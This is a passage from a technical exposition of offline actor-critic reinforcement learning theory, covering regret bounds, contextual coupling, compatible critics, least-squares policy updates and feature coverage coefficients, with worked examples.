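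where KL(π_cp ‖ π_1) is the divergence averaged over the states that the comparator visits. The proof looks at one state at a time. Let F_k(s, a) be the sum of the first k critics, and let

Z_k(s) = Σ_a π_1(a | s) exp(ηF_k(s, a))

At the start Z_0(s) = 1, and round k multiplies Z by the average of exp(ηf_k(s, a)) over the actions of π_k. Because f_k lies between 0 and V_max, Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random variables, gives

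log Z_k(s) − log Z_{k−1}(s) ≤ ηf_k(s, π_k) + η²V_max²/8

Summing over the rounds gives an upper bound on log Z_K(s) in terms of the values that the algorithm's own policies achieved. Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound in terms of the comparator:

log Z_K(s) ≥ η Σ_k f_k(s, π_cp) − KL(π_cp(·|s) ‖ π_1(·|s))

Combining the two bounds and dividing by η leaves

Σ_k [ f_k(s, π_cp) − f_k(s, π_k) ] ≤ KL(π_cp(·|s) ‖ π_1(·|s))/η + ηKV_max²/8

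The first term on the right falls as η increases, and the second rises. Averaging over the comparator's states and choosing the η that makes the two terms equal gives the stated bound. This η depends on the unknown comparator, but a step size twice or half the best value raises the bound by only 25%.

If π_1 is uniform over a finite action set A, the divergence is at most log|A|. The bound then falls to 1% of V_max after about 3,500 rounds with two actions, and after about 35,000 with 1,000 actions. The original analysis used log|A| instead of the divergence, and its bound, 2V_max√(2 log|A|/K), was at least four times as large. Using the divergence also makes the bound useful when there are infinitely many actions. If π_1 and the comparator draw actions from normal distributions with the same variance and means two standard deviations apart, the divergence is 2, and the bound falls to 1%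 of V_max after 10,000 rounds.

The divergence is infinite if the comparator always picks a single action from a continuous range. Li and colleagues cover this case when the actions form a bounded convex set of dimension m and the critic's value changes at a rate of at most L with the action, so many actions near the comparator's are almost as good. If the policy starts as the uniform distribution, the regret is at most V_max√(m log K/(2K)) + LB/K, where B is the diameter of the set.

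### Why the actor needs no coverage

The data distribution d^D appears nowhere in this proof. The inequality holds in every state, so it also holds for any weighted average over states:

Reg_K/K = E_{s∼d^π_cp}[ (1/K) Σ_k ( f_k(s, π_cp) − f_k(s, π_k) ) ]

The algorithm does not require the comparator's state-visitation frequencies, because the regret is small in every state and therefore small under any weighting of the states. Coverage matters only for the critic. If the data cover the comparator poorly, f_k may be wrong in the states that the comparator visits, which would make ε_b large, but the actor's regret relative to f_k is still small.

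Updating each state separately restricts the choice of policy. After k − 1 rounds, the policy is proportional to π_1(a | s) exp(η(f_1 + … + f_{k−1})(s, a)), so the critics determine it completely. It cannot be, for example, a neural network with its own parameters.

The growing sum of critics also slows down learning. Each additional round multiplies the number of policies that the algorithm could produce, and the critic has to be reliable for all of them. In the analysis by Xie and colleagues, the regret after K rounds falls as 1/√K, but part of the critic's error bound grows as (K/n)^{1/3}, where n is the number of tuples. Setting K proportional to n^{2/5} balances the two best and gives an overall error of order n^{−1/5}, so halving the error takes 32 times as much data. A direct search over all policies for the highest pessimistic return has an error of order n^{−1/2} and needs only four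 times as much data to halve it, but is usually infeasible. Xie and colleagues regard their count of the policies as conservative. With linear critics, the overall error improves to order n^{−1/3}.

### One parameter vector for all states

Practical methods usually give the policy its own parameters θ and move them in a direction v_k each round. A single step changes the action probabilities in many states, so a direction that improves the policy in one state can make it worse in another. Li and colleagues call this problem contextual coupling.

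It already arises in the two-state process. The policy π has a single parameter, θ = log 3 ≈ 1.10, and chooses action 1 with probability σ(θ) in s_1 and σ(−θ) in s_2, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−z}). The state-wise update raised these probabilities to 6/7 and 2/5. The first requires θ = log 6 ≈ 1.79 and the second requires θ = log 1.5 ≈ 0.41, so any change in θ that improves the policy in one state makes it worse in the other.

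A good compromise depends on how much each state matters. The relevant weights are the comparator's state frequencies, which the learner does not have. An obvious substitute is to use the frequencies in the data and choose the policy in the parametric class that maximises

E_{s∼d^D}[ f_k(s, π) − (1/η) KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_k(·|s)) ]

This method, contextual mirror descent, amounts to performing the state-wise update and then finding the closest policy in the class, with each state weighted by how often it appears in the data. The coin-flip data contain s_1 three times as often as s_2, so a small step increases θ. With the same critic and comparator, the method would decrease θ if the data contained s_2 three times as often as s_1.

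Coverage does not solve this problem, because the transfer lemma does not apply to the regret, whose sign can differ between states. According to Li and colleagues, a 2022 analysis of an adversarially trained actor-critic by Cheng and colleagues allows separate policy parameters but relies on the strong assumption that the actor's optimiser already achieves low regret against every comparator in the class.

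### Two problems that no local update can tell apart

Li and colleagues prove that the difficulty is not specific to contextual mirror descent. They define a local update as a rule that chooses v_k from the past parameters and from certain statistics of the data distribution. For a state drawn from d^D, these statistics describe jointly

- how often the data contain each action in that state,
- how the policy's action probabilities there depend on θ, and
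- the values that the critics so far assign to the actions there.

The rule may be random, but it must be the same for every problem. It can use any average of scores, divergences, advantages or squared errors over the data. The definition assumes these statistics are exact, as if the dataset were infinite. The rule cannot use the identity of a state, the transitions or the distribution of starting states. Contextual mirror descent, the least-squares policy update and the distributionally robust policy update are all local updates.

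The proof uses two contextual bandits, which are decision problems with only one step (γ = 0). Both have states s_1 and s_2 and actions 0 and 1, and the reward equals the action. The policy is π_θ(1 | s) = σ(θx(s)), with x(s_1) = 1 and x(s_2) = −1. Each state-action pair has probability 1/4 in the data. The problems differ only in their starting state, which is always s_1 in the first, M₊, and always s_2 in the second, M₋.

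The comparator is θ = log 3 in M₊ and θ = −log 3 in M₋. Each comparator chooses action 1 with probability 3/4 in the state that matters, so its return is 3/4. Its occupancy in that state is 3/4 for action 1 and 1/4 for action 0, while the data distribution puts 1/4 on each state-action pair, so C = 3. The coefficient is at most 4 for every other policy. Because there is only one step, the exact critic is f_k(s, a) = a for every policy.

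A local update receives the same data frequencies, policy class and critic values in both problems. Starting from the same θ_1, it therefore chooses the same direction v_1, or draws it from the same distribution if the rule is random. The next parameter then has the same distribution in both problems, and so does the parameter after every later round. But the return is σ(θ) in M₊ and σ(−θ) in M₋, so raising it requires increasing θ in M₊ and decreasing θ in M₋.

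| θ | Return in M₊ | Return in M₋ | Regret in M₊ | Regret in M₋ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| log 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.20 | 0.70 |

Since σ(θ) + σ(−θ) = 1, the two regrets always add up to

(3/4 − σ(θ)) + (3/4 − σ(−θ)) = 1/2

In every round, at least one of them is therefore 1/4 or more. Their averages over K rounds also add up to 1/2, so in at least one of the two problems the expected average regret is at least 1/4, however large K is.

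Averaging over the data hides this failure. The average of f(s, π_θ) over the two states is [σ(θ) + σ(−θ)]/2 = 1/2 for every θ, so the data-averaged regret against either comparator is zero in every round. In contextual mirror descent, only the divergence penalty then depends on θ, so θ stays at its initial value.

The failure in this example comes from the shared parameter, and the other conditions are favourable. The critic is exact, the policy class is smooth and contains both comparators, and the data cover every policy with a small coefficient. Pessimistic soft policy iteration succeeds on the same example because it can raise the probability of action 1 in both states. With a uniform starting policy, the divergence from either comparator is about 0.13, so the regret bound is 0.18 after two rounds and 0.026 after 100.

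### Data that a real policy could have collected

One could object that the two bandits are artificial. A learner that knows the starting state could tell them apart immediately. No policy could have collected the data, because a policy in a one-step problem visits only starting states, and half of the data come from a state in which no trajectory starts.

Li and colleagues answer with a three-state problem in which every trajectory starts in the known state s_0, a behaviour policy collects the data, and γ = 3/4. Action 0 leads to s_1, while action 1 leads to s_1 with probability 1/4 and to s_2 with probability 3/4. The process then stays in that state forever. The reward is zero in s_0 and equals the action in the other two states. For every θ, the policy chooses action 1 with probability 1/2 in s_0, σ(θ) in s_1 and σ(−θ) in s_2.

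Every policy in this class reaches s_1 with probability 5/8 and s_2 with probability 3/8, so its return is

J(π_θ) = (γ/(1 − γ)) · [ (5/8)σ(θ) + (3/8)σ(−θ) ] = 9/8 + (3/4)σ(θ)

Raising θ is therefore the right choice. The behaviour policy, however, chooses action 1 in s_0 with probability 2/3, so s_1 and s_2 appear equally often in the data. It chooses action 1 with probability 3/4 in both of these states, so their action frequencies are also the same. The comparator is θ = log 3, and its density coverage coefficient is only 2.25.

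If the method starts at θ = 0, the exact critic assigns the value a + 3/2 to action a in both s_1 and s_2. Raising θ helps in s_1 exactly as much as it hurts in s_2, and the data weight the two states equally, so the local statistics give no reason to move θ in either direction.

The proof assumes sign symmetry, meaning that reversing the sign of the parameters throughout must reverse the direction of the update. At θ = 0, reversing the sign only swaps the roles of s_1 and s_2, which leaves the statistics unchanged. A deterministic rule must then satisfy v_1 = −v_1, so v_1 = 0. The parameter stays at zero, and the same argument applies in every later round. The return remains 3/2, while the comparator's is 27/16. Multiplying the difference of 3/16 by 1 − γ = 1/4 gives a regret of 3/64 per round.

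This result is narrower than the one for the two bandits. It requires a deterministic, sign-symmetric rule that starts exactly at zero, and a random first step would break the tie. After such a step, the exact critic's value in s_0, which equals the current policy's return, would rise above 3/2 or fall below it, and a rule that tracked this value could find the right direction. Standard methods are not designed to do this. Contextual mirror descent and the least-squares and robust policy updates are all sign-symmetric if they break ties symmetrically, and all of them stay at zero.

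### The cost of non-local updates

These results need not apply to an update that uses the state frequencies of the current policy instead of those in the data. One such update follows the policy gradient, which is the average of A_k(s, a)∇log π_k(a | s) over d^{π_k}. In M₊ the current policy visits only s_1, so this update raises θ, and in M₋ it lowers θ.

Such an update is not local, because d^{π_k} depends on the transitions. The two-state process and its twin with coin-flip transitions have the same data, policy class and exact critic at θ = log 3, so any local rule must make the same update in both. But the current policy visits s_1 less often in the original, so the policy gradient is 3/40 there and 3/32 in the twin. Li and colleagues also calculate a natural-gradient version, which fits the advantage by least squares under d^{π_k}. Its direction is 2/5 in the original and 1/2 in the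 twin.

To compute these averages offline, the learner has to reweight the data. One way is to multiply the action-probability ratios along each trajectory. When the coin-flip policy collects the data and π is the target, the squared weight after t steps averages 1.25^t, which is about 87 at t = 20 and 70,000 at t = 50. Discounting outweighs this growth when γ = 1/2, but not when γ is above about 0.9, and the estimate then becomes too noisy to use.

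The alternative is to estimate the ratio d^{π_k}/d^D for individual state-action pairs. This avoids the long products, but it generally requires the data to cover every policy the algorithm might produce. A pessimistic critic is meant to avoid that requirement, so reweighting this way would give up the critic's main advantage.

The other option is to keep the update local and restrict the actor and critic. In the two bandits, the critic's advantage equals the score in s_1 and the negative of the score in s_2, so a linear update would need v = 1 in s_1 and v = −1 in s_2. Compatibility rules this out by requiring a single v that works in every state.

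## Fitting the policy update by least squares on the data

Compatibility first arose in online learning, where an inaccurate critic could give the actor the wrong update direction. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (1999), found a type of critic that gives exactly the right direction even if it fits Q^π poorly. Their method fits the critic to data from the current policy. An offline learner has only a fixed dataset, so it needs a different regression and a different justification for it.

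### Compatible critics

The gradient of the return with respect to the policy parameters is

∇J(π_θ) = (1/(1 − γ)) E_{(s,a)∼d^{π_θ}}[ Q^{π_θ}(s, a) ∇log π_θ(a | s) ]

Changing θ also changes how often the policy visits each state, but the formula contains no derivative of the occupancy. A learner with a substitute for Q^{π_θ} can therefore estimate the gradient by averaging over the states its current policy visits.

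Suppose the substitute is linear in the score, f_w(s, a) = wᵀ∇log π_θ(a | s), and w minimises the mean squared error under the policy's own occupancy:

E_{d^{π_θ}}[ (Q^{π_θ} − wᵀ∇log π_θ)² ]

At the minimum the derivative with respect to w is zero, which gives

E_{d^{π_θ}}[ (Q^{π_θ} − wᵀ∇log π_θ) ∇log π_θ ] = 0

So Q^{π_θ} and f_w have the same average when multiplied by the score, and this average is 1 − γ times the gradient. Replacing Q^{π_θ} with f_w therefore leaves the gradient unchanged, however large the remaining error.

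The score averages to zero under the policy in every state, and so does f_w. The fitted critic therefore approximates the advantage and does not show which states are better than others. For a log-linear policy, the critic is linear in the same features φ, centred in each state. Sutton and colleagues credit Tsitsiklis with pointing out that linear critics may be the only ones that satisfy their condition.

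The proof requires the regression and the gradient to use the same distribution, the occupancy of the current policy. This occupancy changes when the policy does, so after each update the learner needs new data or new weights on the old data.

### The natural policy gradient

An ordinary gradient step depends on the units of the parameters. Rescaling one parameter leaves the set of policies unchanged but alters the direction of the step. Kakade, in *A Natural Policy Gradient* (2001), measured the size of a step by how much it changes the action probabilities. For a small step v, the measure is vᵀFv, where

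F = E_{(s,a)∼d^{π_θ}}[ ∇log π_θ(a | s) ∇log π_θ(a | s)ᵀ ]

is the Fisher information matrix of the policy. The steepest direction under this measure is the natural policy gradient, F⁻¹∇J(π_θ).

The equation above for the best w can be written as Fw = (1 − γ)∇J(π_θ), so w = (1 − γ)F⁻¹∇J(π_θ), which points in the direction of the natural gradient. Kakade proved this for the average reward per step, with long-run state frequencies in place of the discounted occupancy. For the policy π in the two-state process, w is the natural-gradient direction of 2/5 from the previous section.

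Kakade also showed that an infinitely long natural-gradient step turns a log-linear policy into one that takes the fitted critic's best action in every state. The ordinary gradient only leads to an action better than the policy's average.

The difference was large in an experiment with two states, where the policy initially spent 80% of its time in the less rewarding one. The ordinary gradient scales the learning in each state by how often the policy visits it, so it made the policy even more likely to stay in the common state. The frequency of the better state fell from 0.2 to as little as 10⁻⁷ before the policy recovered. The natural gradient reached the best policy about ten million times faster. In the video game Tetris, it also improved much faster than the ordinary gradient, and its performance did not later collapse, unlike that of a greedy method.

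Sutton and colleagues proved convergence to a policy where the gradient is zero, but the gradient can also be tiny when the policy is far from the best one. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a chain of H + 2 states in which one of four actions leads towards the reward. If the policy chooses that action with probability below 1/4 in every state, it almost never reaches the reward. With H = 600 and γ = 600/601, their bounds put the gradient's norm below 10⁻⁷¹, although the return is at least about 75 below the optimum.

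Their remedy is to start trajectories from a distribution μ that covers many states. The current policy still generates the regression data, but any policy that starts from μ visits each state with frequency at least (1 − γ)μ(s). If the optimal policy's state frequencies are at most D_∞ times μ, they are at most D_∞/(1 − γ) times the frequencies in the regression data. For two actions, and up to constants, the shortfall after K rounds is

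√( (κ ε_stat + D_∞ ε_approx) / (1 − γ)³ ) + 1/((1 − γ)√K)

Here ε_approx is the mean squared error of the best linear fit, ε_stat is the additional error from finite sampling, and κ is the relative condition number, which compares features instead of densities.

### How each round moves the policy towards the comparator

An offline learner can neither run the current policy nor choose where trajectories start. Li and colleagues therefore base their analysis on the comparator's occupancy. They track the average divergence between the comparator and the current policy:

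D_k = E_{s∼d^π_cp}[ KL(π_cp(·|s) ‖ π_k(·|s)) ]

They assume that log π_θ(a | s) is β-smooth in θ, which means that if the parameters change by δ, the log-probability differs from its linear approximation by at most β‖δ‖²/2. For a log-linear policy, the second derivative of the log-probability is minus the covariance of the features under the policy, so the assumption holds if the features are bounded.

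Round k moves the parameters by ηv_k. If ‖v_k‖ is at most B_L, smoothness gives, for every state and action,

log π_{k+1}(a | s) − log π_k(a | s) ≥ ηv_kᵀ∇log π_k(a | s) − βη²B_L²/2

Now average both sides over the comparator's occupancy. The left-hand side becomes the fall in divergence, because the terms with log π_cp cancel:

D_k − D_{k+1} ≥ η E_{d^π_cp}[ v_kᵀ∇log π_k ] − βη²B_L²/2

The linear function in this inequality should match the critic's advantage A_k. Let err_k be the amount by which it falls short on average under the comparator:

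err_k = E_{d^π_cp}[ A_k − v_kᵀ∇log π_k ]

The comparator's average of A_k is the regret in round k. Substituting and rearranging,

E_{d^π_cp}[A_k] ≤ (D_k − D_{k+1})/η + βηB_L²/2 + err_k

If the step is small and the fit is good, a round with high regret must bring the policy closer to the comparator. This cannot go on indefinitely, since the divergence starts at D_1 and never falls below zero. When the K inequalities are added, all the intermediate divergences cancel, which leaves

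Reg_K/K ≤ D_1/(ηK) + βηB_L²/2 + (1/K) Σ_k err_k

Choosing η = √(2D_1/(βKB_L²)) minimises this bound and gives

Reg_K/K ≤ B_L√(2βD_1/K) + (1/K) Σ_k err_k

As with state-wise mirror descent, the learner does not know D_1 but can use an upper bound such as log|A| instead.

The best step size shrinks as 1/√K, partly because the proof covers any smooth policy class and so has to allow for curvature. In *Linear Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Log Linear Policies*, Yuan, Du and colleagues (2022) proved that online natural gradient methods with log-linear policies converge with any constant step size.

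More rounds reduce the optimisation term but not the average of err_k. The conflict between states that share parameters is part of err_k, because err_k weights the fitting error in each state by the comparator's occupancy.

### The least-squares policy update

Li and colleagues keep err_k small by regressing the critic's advantage on the score over the dataset. They call this the least-squares policy update. It needs N state-action pairs from d^D, a differentiable policy class with initial parameters θ_1, a pessimistic critic oracle, a step size η, a norm limit B_L and a number of rounds K. In each round:

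1. The oracle returns a critic f_k for the current policy π_k.
2. For every pair in the dataset, the learner computes the advantage A_k(s, a) = f_k(s, a) − f_k(s, π_k) and the score ∇log π_k(a | s).
3. Among all vectors v with ‖v‖ ≤ B_L, it finds the v_k that minimises the average of (A_k(s, a) − vᵀ∇log π_k(a | s))² over the N pairs.
4. It sets θ_{k+1} = θ_k + ηv_k.

The algorithm outputs the uniform mixture of π_1, …, π_K. Step 3 is a convex problem with one unknown per policy parameter. The learner can use the same N pairs in every round. The pairs may also come from a source that records only states and actions, such as an expert's annotations.

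With unlimited data, the loss in round k is

L_k(v) = E_{d^D}[ (A_k − vᵀ∇log π_k)² ]

The loss is never negative, so the transfer lemma applies to it. For any v_k,

err_k ≤ √( E_{d^π_cp}[ (A_k − v_kᵀ∇log π_k)² ] ) ≤ √( C · L_k(v_k) )

This step was not available for the regret itself, whose sign varies between states.

### Why the regression does not reweight the data

If the learner weighted each pair by d^{π_k}/d^D, step 3 would fit the same function under the current policy's occupancy and, with an exact critic, return the natural gradient. These weights are hard to estimate, as the previous section described. They would also weight the fit toward the wrong states, because err_k is an average over the comparator's occupancy, not the current policy's.

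In the two-state process, the policy that always takes action 1 has C = 4 relative to the coin-flip data. It spends half its discounted time taking action 1 in s_2, whereas π does so only 7.5% of the time. Reweighting the data to π would therefore raise the largest ratio from 4 to 0.5/0.075 ≈ 6.7. The data can cover a comparator better than the current policy does, especially early in training.

The natural gradient has the advantage that a small enough step always increases the return if the critic is exact and the gradient is not zero. This is because F⁻¹ is positive definite, so the step has a positive inner product with the gradient. A least-squares step on the fixed data may reduce the return in some rounds. Its guarantee is for the average over all rounds, relative to a comparator that the data cover.

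### The guarantee with a finite dataset

The regression can only be as good as the best linear fit. Let v_k* minimise L_k without a norm limit, and let the compatibility error ε_CFA be an upper bound on L_k(v_k*) that holds in every round. Li and colleagues assume that v_k* satisfies the norm limit and split err_k into two parts:

err_k = E_{d^π_cp}[ A_k − v_k*ᵀ∇log π_k ] + E_{d^π_cp}[ (v_k* − v_k)ᵀ∇log π_k ]

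The first part comes from the limits of a linear fit and is at most √(C ε_CFA). The second comes from having only N pairs. To bound it, they use the second-moment matrix of the score in the data,

Σ_k = E_{d^D}[ ∇log π_k ∇log π_kᵀ ]

This matrix has the same form as the Fisher matrix, but it averages over d^D. Expanding the square shows that the loss of v_k exceeds that of v_k* by exactly (v_k − v_k*)ᵀΣ_k(v_k − v_k*). The transfer lemma therefore bounds the second part by √C times the square root of this excess.

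Now let G be the largest possible norm of the score, and let λ_min > 0 be a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_k over all rounds. Suppose N is large enough for the condition given below. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to constants, the regret is then at most

Reg_K/K ≲ B_L√(βD_1/K) + √(C ε_CFA) + G√(C ε_CFA Comp/(λ_min N)) + terms of order 1/N

where Comp is a logarithmic measure of the size of the critic and policy classes. The first term is the optimisation error from the regret lemma and the second is the compatibility bias, which no amount of data or training removes. The third is the estimation error.

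ε_CFA appears in the estimation error because the residual of the best fit acts like noise. Over the full distribution, the residual times the score averages exactly to zero. Over N sampled pairs, the average is typically of order G√(ε_CFA/N), and this shifts the fitted vector. The estimation term equals the bias multiplied by G√(Comp/(λ_min N)), so it is the smaller of the two once N exceeds G² Comp/λ_min.

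λ_min measures how much information the data contain about the least visible direction in parameter space. If it were zero, some direction v would satisfy vᵀ∇log π_k = 0 at every pair in the data. The regression could then add any multiple of that direction without changing the loss, even though it might strongly affect the comparator's actions.

A positive λ_min is not enough if the sample happens to miss such a direction. The burn-in condition is

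N ≥ (32G²/λ_min) · log(2dM/δ)

where d is the number of parameters. The learned policies depend on the data, so the condition has to cover every policy that the method might reach. M is the number of points in a grid fine enough to represent all of them. With this many pairs, the sample version of Σ_k is, with high probability, at least half the true matrix in every direction, for all these policies at once.

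The eigenvalues of Σ_k sum to at most G², so λ_min is at most G²/d. The condition therefore requires at least 32d · log(2d/δ) pairs, even in the best case. For 10 parameters and δ = 0.05, this is about 1,900 pairs before allowing for M.

The norm limit can also depend on λ_min. Setting B_L = GV_max/λ_min always makes the limit large enough to include v_k*, but it also makes the optimisation term proportional to 1/λ_min. Halving λ_min then requires four times as many rounds for the same bound.

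### Two cases with an exact fit

The bias is zero when the actor and the critic are compatible. Li and colleagues identify two cases in which this holds by construction.

The first is the tabular softmax policy, which has a separate parameter θ(s, a) for every state-action pair and makes π_θ(a | s) proportional to exp(θ(s, a)). For any vector v with one entry per pair,

vᵀ∇log π_k(a | s) = v(s, a) − Σ_{a′} π_k(a′ | s) v(s, a′)

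The advantage averages to zero under the policy, so choosing v = A_k makes the sum zero and the right-hand side equal to A_k(s, a), for any critic class. Adding ηA_k to the parameters gives the state-wise update of pessimistic soft policy iteration.

Agarwal and colleagues show that the online natural gradient also reduces to this update for a tabular softmax policy. The current policy's state frequencies weight both the gradient and the Fisher matrix, so these weights cancel. With exact gradients and rewards between 0 and 1, the method comes within ε of the optimal return after at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) rounds, regardless of the number of states or actions.

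The tabular case is of limited use for the regression. The data must contain every state-action pair whose parameter the learner is to estimate. Also, adding a constant to all the parameters of one state does not change the policy, so λ_min is zero unless the learner fixes one parameter in each state.

The second case scales to large state spaces. The policy is log-linear with features φ, and the critic is linear in the same features, possibly with an offset that depends only on the state:

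f_k(s, a) = w_kᵀφ(s, a) + c_k(s)

Subtracting the average over the policy's actions removes the offset:

A_k(s, a) = w_kᵀ( φ(s, a) − E_{a′∼π_k(·|s)}[φ(s, a′)] ) = w_kᵀ∇log π_k(a | s)

So v = w_k gives zero loss. If Σ_k is invertible, no other vector does, and the regression returns v_k = w_k, provided that ‖w_k‖ ≤ B_L. The new policy satisfies

π_{k+1}(a | s) ∝ π_k(a | s) exp(ηw_kᵀφ(s, a)) ∝ π_k(a | s) exp(ηf_k(s, a))

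because exp(ηc_k(s)) is the same for all actions in a state and disappears when the probabilities are rescaled. The least-squares update is therefore identical to state-wise mirror descent.

Compatibility removes the conflict between states because the best update for each state lies in the parametric class, and one change in θ makes all of these updates at once. The resulting policy therefore also solves contextual mirror descent, whatever weights the data give to the states.

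The two-state process becomes compatible if the policy uses the feature φ(s, a) = a in both states. The policy then chooses action 1 with the same probability everywhere, and the exact critic at θ = 0 gives the following values.

| State and action | Critic's value | Advantage | Score | Advantage / score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s_1, action 0 | 1.125 | −0.625 | −0.5 | 1.25 |
| s_1, action 1 | 2.375 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
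| s_2, action 0 | 1.625 | −0.625 | −0.5 | 1.25 |
| s_2, action 1 | 2.875 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

Both values are 0.5 higher in s_2 than in s_1, but this offset cancels in the advantage. The ratio in the last column is 1.25 for every θ, so each round adds 1.25η to the parameter.

Let the comparator be the policy that always takes action 1, which has a return of 3. Then D_1 = log 2, β = 1/4 and B_L = 1.25. For 100 rounds, the best step size is about 0.19, and the lemma bounds the average regret by 0.074. The actual average regret is about 0.040, and the mixture policy has a return of about 2.92. With the general formula, B_L would be 14 instead of 1.25, and reaching the same bound would take about 125 times as many rounds.

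### Why sampling error disappears

The labels in this regression are the critic's advantages, which the learner calculates exactly for each recorded pair. They therefore have no noise, unlike the labels in ordinary regression, where the error of the fit shrinks only gradually as the sample grows. Any mistakes in the critic are already part of its Bellman error, which the oracle's tolerances cover.

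If the actor and critic are compatible, every recorded pair gives an exact linear equation in v, A_k(s, a) = vᵀ∇log π_k(a | s). These equations have only one solution, w_k, once the recorded scores span the parameter space, which the burn-in condition ensures in every round with high probability. More pairs then bring no improvement, and reaching a regret of ε takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε². By contrast, an online method that fits sampled returns has noisy labels even when the linear model is correct.

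In the example, one pair is enough to determine v, since 0.625 = 0.5v gives v = 1.25. The burn-in condition for 100 rounds and δ = 0.05 requires about 1,230 pairs because it has to hold for any critic and every reachable policy.

The example also shows a benefit of using fixed data. As the policy's probability p of taking action 1 approaches 1, the Fisher matrix under the current policy, p(1 − p), approaches zero. Kakade added a small multiple of the identity matrix at every step to keep F from becoming singular. The corresponding quantity under the coin-flip data is ((1 − p)² + p²)/2, which never falls below 1/4, because the data still include the action that the policy now rarely takes.

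When the regression recovers w_k exactly, the actor's bound does not depend on C, because the fit is correct at every state-action pair, including those missing from the data. A learner whose critic uses exactly the policy's features could skip the regression and add ηw_k directly. The regression is useful when the critic's and policy's features only approximately match, for example in neural networks where the actor and critic share some layers.

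Coverage matters again when the solution is inexact. If a numerical solver stops once the average loss on the sample is within ζ of its minimum, err_k can be as large as √(2Cζ) even in the compatible case. C allows for errors of any form, but the remaining error, (w_k − v_k)ᵀ∇log π_k, is linear in the score. The feature coverage coefficient, which is often much smaller, can therefore replace C in this bound.

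## How linear features reduce density coverage to a covariance quantity

When the critic is compatible, an inexact policy update leaves an error that is linear in the score, so a single vector determines this error at every state-action pair. Common pairs in the data therefore provide information about the error at rare or missing ones.

Write φ_k(s, a) for the score ∇log π_k(a | s) and u = w_k − v_k for the error in the update direction. The remaining error, or residual, is then

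e(s, a) = (w_k − v_k)ᵀφ_k(s, a) = uᵀφ_k(s, a)

### Deriving the coefficient

Let μ be the mean score under the comparator and Σ the second-moment matrix of the score in the data:

μ = E_{d^π_cp}[φ_k] and Σ = E_{d^D}[φ_k φ_kᵀ]

The comparator's average residual is uᵀμ, and the mean squared residual on the data is uᵀΣu. If Σ is invertible, uᵀμ is the inner product of Σ^{1/2}u and Σ^{−1/2}μ, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

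|uᵀμ| ≤ √(uᵀΣu) · √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ)

The quantity under the last root is the feature coverage coefficient, C_feat = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ. In terms of the residual,

|E_{d^π_cp}[e]| ≤ √C_feat · √(E_{d^D}[e²])

This bound has the same form as the transfer lemma's, with C_feat in place of C. Li and colleagues take the largest value of μᵀΣ⁻¹μ over all K rounds, so that one number applies to every round.

No smaller constant works for every linear residual, because C_feat is the maximum of a ratio of two quadratic forms, known as a Rayleigh quotient:

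C_feat = max_{u≠0} (uᵀμ)² / (uᵀΣu)

The maximum occurs at u = Σ⁻¹μ, where the numerator is (μᵀΣ⁻¹μ)² and the denominator is μᵀΣ⁻¹μ.

The data only have to cover the direction of μ in parameter space. For example, if μ is an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue λ, then C_feat = ‖μ‖²/λ, however small the other eigenvalues are. C_feat also does not depend on the units of the parameters, because replacing φ_k with Mφ_k for an invertible matrix M turns μ into Mμ and Σ into MΣMᵀ, and M cancels in μᵀΣ⁻¹μ.

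### A comparator in a rare state

The two bandits from the hardness result become compatible if the policy takes action 1 with probability σ(θ) in both states, instead of σ(θ) in one and σ(−θ) in the other. The problem still has two states, two actions and a single step, and both the reward and the exact critic are f(s, a) = a.

Suppose every trajectory starts in s_1, which makes up 0.001 of the data. The remaining 0.999 comes from s_2, and both actions are equally common in each state. The comparator takes action 1 with probability 3/4.

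Each action in s_1 has frequency 0.0005 in the data, so the density ratio is 0.75/0.0005 = 1500 for action 1 and 0.25/0.0005 = 500 for action 0. So C = 1500, and the second-moment coefficient is 0.75 × 1500 + 0.25 × 500 = 1250.

The score is a − σ(θ) in both states. This is also the critic's advantage, so w_k = 1. At θ = 0 the score is 1/2 for action 1 and −1/2 for action 0, which gives

Σ = 1/4, μ = 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 1/4, C_feat = (1/4)² / (1/4) = 0.25

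If the learner used v_k = 0.8 instead of 1, the residual would be 0.2(a − 1/2). Its root mean square on the data is 0.1, and its average under the comparator is 0.05. The feature bound is √0.25 × 0.1 = 0.05, which equals that average. The density bound is √1500 × 0.1 ≈ 3.9, although the advantage never exceeds 0.5 in absolute value.

If we now remove s_1 from the data altogether, C and the second-moment coefficient become infinite. C_feat is still 0.25, because the score depends only on the action and the data from s_2 contain both actions equally often. The regression still gives the right update for s_1, but only because the critic's advantage is the same function of the score in s_1 as in s_2. The critic's tolerance ε_b separately covers errors in the critic's values in s_1.

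### When the data miss a direction

If Σ is singular, there is a nonzero vector z for which zᵀφ_k is zero at every pair in the data, so adding any multiple of z to v_k doesn't change the regression's fit. If zᵀμ is also nonzero, doing so can change the comparator's average residual by any amount, so C_feat is infinite.

If zᵀμ = 0 for every such z, or equivalently if μ lies in the range of Σ, the missing directions have no effect on the comparator's average. The coefficient is then μᵀΣ⁺μ, where the pseudoinverse Σ⁺ inverts Σ on its range and maps the missing directions to zero.

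For example, suppose a policy has separate parameters θ_1 and θ_2 for two states s_1 and s_2, and the data contain only s_2. The comparator visits both states, but in s_1 it chooses actions with the same probabilities as the current policy. The data contain no information about θ_1, but the θ_1 component of the score averages to zero under the policy's own action probabilities, so μ has no component in that direction and C_feat is finite.

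If the next update changed θ_1 arbitrarily, the policy and comparator would no longer agree in s_1, so μ would leave the range of Σ and C_feat would become infinite. Choosing the minimum-norm regression solution avoids this because it leaves θ_1 unchanged.

### The correction weight

The density ratio ρ(s, a) = d^π_cp(s, a)/d^D(s, a) transfers the average of any function from the data to the comparator. A weight that only has to work for linear functions of the score can be much simpler. Li and colleagues use the correction weight

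ω(s, a) = μᵀΣ⁻¹φ_k(s, a)

For any residual e = uᵀφ_k,

E_{d^D}[ω e] = μᵀΣ⁻¹ E_{d^D}[φ_k φ_kᵀ] u = μᵀΣ⁻¹Σu = μᵀu = E_{d^π_cp}[e]
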